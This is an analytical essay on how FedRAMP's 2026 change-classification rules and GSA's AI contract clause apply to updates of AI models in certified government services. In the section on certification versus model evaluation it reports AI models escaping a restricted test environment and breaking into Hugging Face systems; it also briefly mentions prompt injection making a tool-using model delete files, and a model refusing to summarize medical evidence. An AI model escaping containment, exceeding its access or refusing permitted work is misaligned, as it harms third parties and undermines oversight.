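FedRAMP's 2026 rules give two examples that involve AI. A provider that adds models to an approved AI service is making an adaptive change, as long as it does not expose agency data to "new services". A provider that adds an AI capability is making a transformative change if the capability "impacts federal customer data in a different way than existing services or capabilities". FedRAMP says this could happen if the provider connects a new outside service or trains on agency data. In both examples, the category depends on what happens to the data, not on how much the new model differs from the old one.

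Both examples appear in the version FedRAMP published on 1 December 2025 but not in its draft guidance of 15 May 2025. The December version's history begins with a first release on 17 June 2025 and mentions no new examples after that, so FedRAMP probably added both in the month after the draft, though it does not seem to have given a date. FedRAMP left both examples unchanged when it edited the rules in October 2026.

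FedRAMP also included the examples in its instructions for Rev5 providers that still had to request approval. Under those instructions, adding a model to an approved AI service was an adaptive change and needed an official's consent, even if agency data stayed where it was. A provider might have argued under the 2018 list that a new model was "more of the same", but the instructions made that argument harder.

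The examples are only guidance, so a provider still has to apply the general tests for each type of change. In December 2025 FedRAMP described the examples as "for discussion purposes ONLY" and told providers not to use them as a checklist. The current rules present them as tips.

### Three model updates

Suppose the document service from the earlier sections now has its drafting button, and the certification covers it. The model behind the button runs on the provider's own servers.

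If the provider patches the software that loads the model and passes requests to it, the change is routine. The provider records how it classified the patch and sends no notice. FedRAMP advises against formal notices for routine work. The same patch would be adaptive if it had known breaking changes or would interrupt the service.

A few weeks later, the provider puts a newer model on the same servers, and no additional company handles agency text. This matches FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change almost exactly. If the provider finishes the update on Friday 10 July 2026, it has to notify agencies by Friday 24 July.

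FedRAMP's example covers adding a model, but many updates replace one. A replacement is probably adaptive too, because FedRAMP lists swapping one managed database for a similar one as adaptive. But a replacement affects agencies more than an addition does, because they can't keep using the old model while they try out the new one.

The provider might instead send drafting requests to a model hosted by a company that has never handled this service's data. This adds a new outside service, so the change is transformative. If the provider first notifies agencies on 10 July, it must send its final plans by 7 August and can start work on 21 August.

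Under this wording, the company that hosts a model matters more than the company that made it. Suppose a provider using Amazon Bedrock switches from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one. If both run on AWS's servers and no data leaves them, the change looks adaptive because no new service receives data, even though the two models may answer quite differently. Moving the same Anthropic model from Bedrock to Anthropic's own servers looks transformative, although its answers might not change. FedRAMP discusses neither case, so both readings are inferences.

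It is also unclear how small a model update must be for a provider to make it without notifying agencies. Developers sometimes adjust a model without giving it a new name. FedRAMP treats code updates with "normal fixes and improvements as part of a regular development cycle" as routine. A provider that retuned its model every week could claim that the retuning fits this description, or decide that it is unlikely to affect security or privacy and so is not a significant change. The provider would not notify agencies in either case.

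### A model that gains tools

A harder case is a model that stays on the same servers but can do more. Until now, the drafting model has only returned text, which staff could use or ignore. The new version can search the agency's document store, edit files and email them to people. No new company receives agency data, so the update seems to match the adaptive example.

The update also seems to fit the description of a transformative change, because the new model can overwrite files that the old one could not alter. FedRAMP requires a provider to ask whether a change is transformative before calling it adaptive, so an update that fits both descriptions is transformative. FedRAMP's general tests also support this classification. They treat a change as transformative if it alters the service's risks or requires customers to do something significantly different. Here, the customer agency would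 have to decide which folders the model may edit, and an instruction hidden in a document could now cause the model to delete a file, when before it could only have spoiled a draft.

The provider can reasonably reply that staff could already edit and email documents in the service, so a model with only its user's permissions does nothing to the data that the service did not already allow. FedRAMP's comparison of a new capability with "existing services or capabilities" gives this argument some support. The argument is fairly convincing for a tool that searches only the user's own files, but much weaker for a model that sends emails without asking anyone first, because the service previously needed a person to send them.

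It is safer to treat adding a model that can edit or send without confirmation as a transformative change, while adding a limited search tool could be adaptive. This is an inference, since FedRAMP's examples do not mention tools or AI agents. If a provider installed the new model in July with its tools switched off and turned them on in September, it would have to classify the September change separately, even though the model itself had not changed.

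### How GPT-5.6 reached agencies

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software, received FedRAMP Moderate authorization through 20x in April 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that agencies could already use GPT-5.5 there and that it would keep "expanding supported features using the Significant Change Notification process". The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would classify a new model.

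OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July and to federal customers a day later, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The existing certification, which applies to the whole service, covered the models. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got them in late July, according to an unnamed source in the article. The article does not explain the later date, but the models had already been released, so the cause may be the department's own preparations or purchasing arrangements.

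Neither OpenAI nor Nextgov/FCW says which category OpenAI used. The one-day wait would fit an adaptive change, for which notice would have been due by 24 July if OpenAI finished on 10 July. For a transformative change, OpenAI would have had to notify agencies in late May, about a month before it showed the models to selected partners. It could have given that notice privately, so the dates do not show which category it used.

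One day is far shorter than the almost four months it took for GPT-5.4 to reach AWS GovCloud, but the change procedure was not the only difference between the two cases. OpenAI was updating a service it ran itself, while AWS had to wait for an exclusivity agreement to end and then install another company's model.

### Certifying a service and evaluating a model

Suppose a benefits agency uses the drafting service to summarize claims. The provider installs a new model that writes more smoothly but more often leaves out exceptions to the eligibility rules. It also refuses to summarize some medical evidence that the old model handled. The servers, access rules and data flows stay the same, and under FedRAMP's example the change is adaptive.

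The notice must summarize the effect on customers, and a careful provider might mention these problems there. But none of the ten required items is a test of accuracy, bias or refusals. FedRAMP expects the provider to verify existing functions after an adaptive change. It sets no standard for how well a model must answer, though, so a provider might check only that the button still produces a draft.

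FedRAMP's treatment of AI services elsewhere has a similar focus. Its criteria for prioritizing conversational AI services include single sign-on, role-based access control, and a guarantee that customer data stays separate.

There is a decent case for keeping model quality out of a security programme, because agencies use the same model for very different work. A test of how well it summarizes benefit claims would not help a team that uses it to write software. Each agency is better placed to test the model on its own tasks, but it needs time and access to do that. With an adaptive change, it may not learn about the new model until staff are already using it.

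The difference between the two kinds of review became clearer in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking abilities and had loosened their usual safeguards. Federal customers had been able to use GPT-5.6 for 11 days.

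The break-in did not involve the certified service. ChatGPT Enterprise's encryption and access controls, which are the kind of controls certification covers, could have worked perfectly throughout. Model evaluation is the way to examine what a model will do in pursuit of a difficult goal. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded to the incident by telling providers to fix vulnerabilities faster, and he announced no new enforcement action. He was concerned about whether cloud services could withstand attacks by AI. The notification rules do not address whether agencies should have had a say before a model with those abilities was added to a service they already used.

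Other parts of the government do test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 before its public release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A White House official told Axios that such testing was voluntary and companies did not need permission to release a model. FedRAMP's notification rules do not require this testing, so a provider could run a certified service on a model the centre had never tested. Agencies can also try models from several companies on USAi, a GSA testing platform described in FedScoop's *GSA unveils USAi*. This helps them compare models, but a model may behave differently inside a provider's product, where the provider adds its own instructions and filters.

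### GSA's AI contract clause

GSA covered some of this gap with a contract clause issued in late September 2026. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model or a product in which one is a material feature. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, by the FedScoop reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output more biased or less truthful, or that weakens the model's performance or safety guardrails. The government can also run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.

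The benefits agency's new model would probably trigger this requirement, because leaving out eligibility exceptions makes its summaries worse. If the clause had applied in July, a provider that discovered the problem on 10 July would have had to report it by 17 July, a week before its FedRAMP notice was due. The report would also have been more useful to the agency than the notice. According to Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), it has to cover the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects the contractor found.

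The clause also helps when a model is replaced. Zava notes that before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. During that time, the benefits agency could run the same hundred claims through both models and compare the summaries. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), adds that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. A provider could not avoid the clause by using standard terms that allow model changes without notice.

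These protections have several limits. Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the decline, so the report may come long after the model goes live. A contractor that runs few tests will find few declines, and the deadline gives it no reason to run more. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once available.

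The clause also applies to a limited set of contracts. It took effect on 19 October 2026, after GPT-5.6 had reached agencies, and contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA intended an earlier draft for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so an agency that buys an AI service through its own separate contract may have none of these rights. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

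The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, but that wording is vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version still left some room for political pressure on vendors, though less than earlier drafts. An agency's power to reject inaccurate models could also let an official reject a model for political reasons.

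### Letting providers classify their own updates

The provider chooses the category, and calling an update adaptive saves it six weeks, during which a newer model may come out. The provider therefore has a good reason to classify a doubtful case, such as the model with tools, as adaptive.

Agencies can check some of these decisions because every notice includes the provider's reasons for choosing the category and a copy of its impact analysis. If an official learns from an "adaptive" notice that the model can now edit files, they can challenge the label, although the model will already be running. Providers send no notice for updates they treat as routine, and only FedRAMP can ask for the audit records. FedRAMP does not seem to have published any reviews of how providers classify changes, so it is hard to judge how much the possibility of an inspection deters providers from misclassifying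 them.

When FedRAMP finds a problem, it can use a corrective action plan to make the provider seek approval for later changes. That could be a serious penalty for a company that sells agencies quick access to new models. But it applies to future updates, and it cannot recover data the provider has already sent to another company.

An agency can also protect itself in its contract, for example by requiring notice before any model change or the right to keep the old model for three months. A large department may be able to get such terms from a major AI company, but a small agency probably has to accept what GSA has negotiated.

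Finally, an agency can stop using the service. GSA's clause allows a less drastic version of this step, in which the government suspends use of the model alone. The benefits agency could turn off the drafting button and keep its documents, if the company built the service so that the button can be turned off separately.

These checks suit questions of fact better than questions of judgement. An assessor can confirm from the system's connections whether agency data goes to a new company. But the provider decides whether a new ability affects data "in a different way", and its view stands until somebody objects.

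In February 2026, FedRAMP defended the process, saying it still required strict change management and "doesn't just open the door for random change". FedRAMP also expects officials to account for future changes when they first accept a service. That is difficult with AI: an official who accepted ChatGPT Enterprise in April 2026 could have tested GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first unveiled to selected partners in late June and had added to the service by July.
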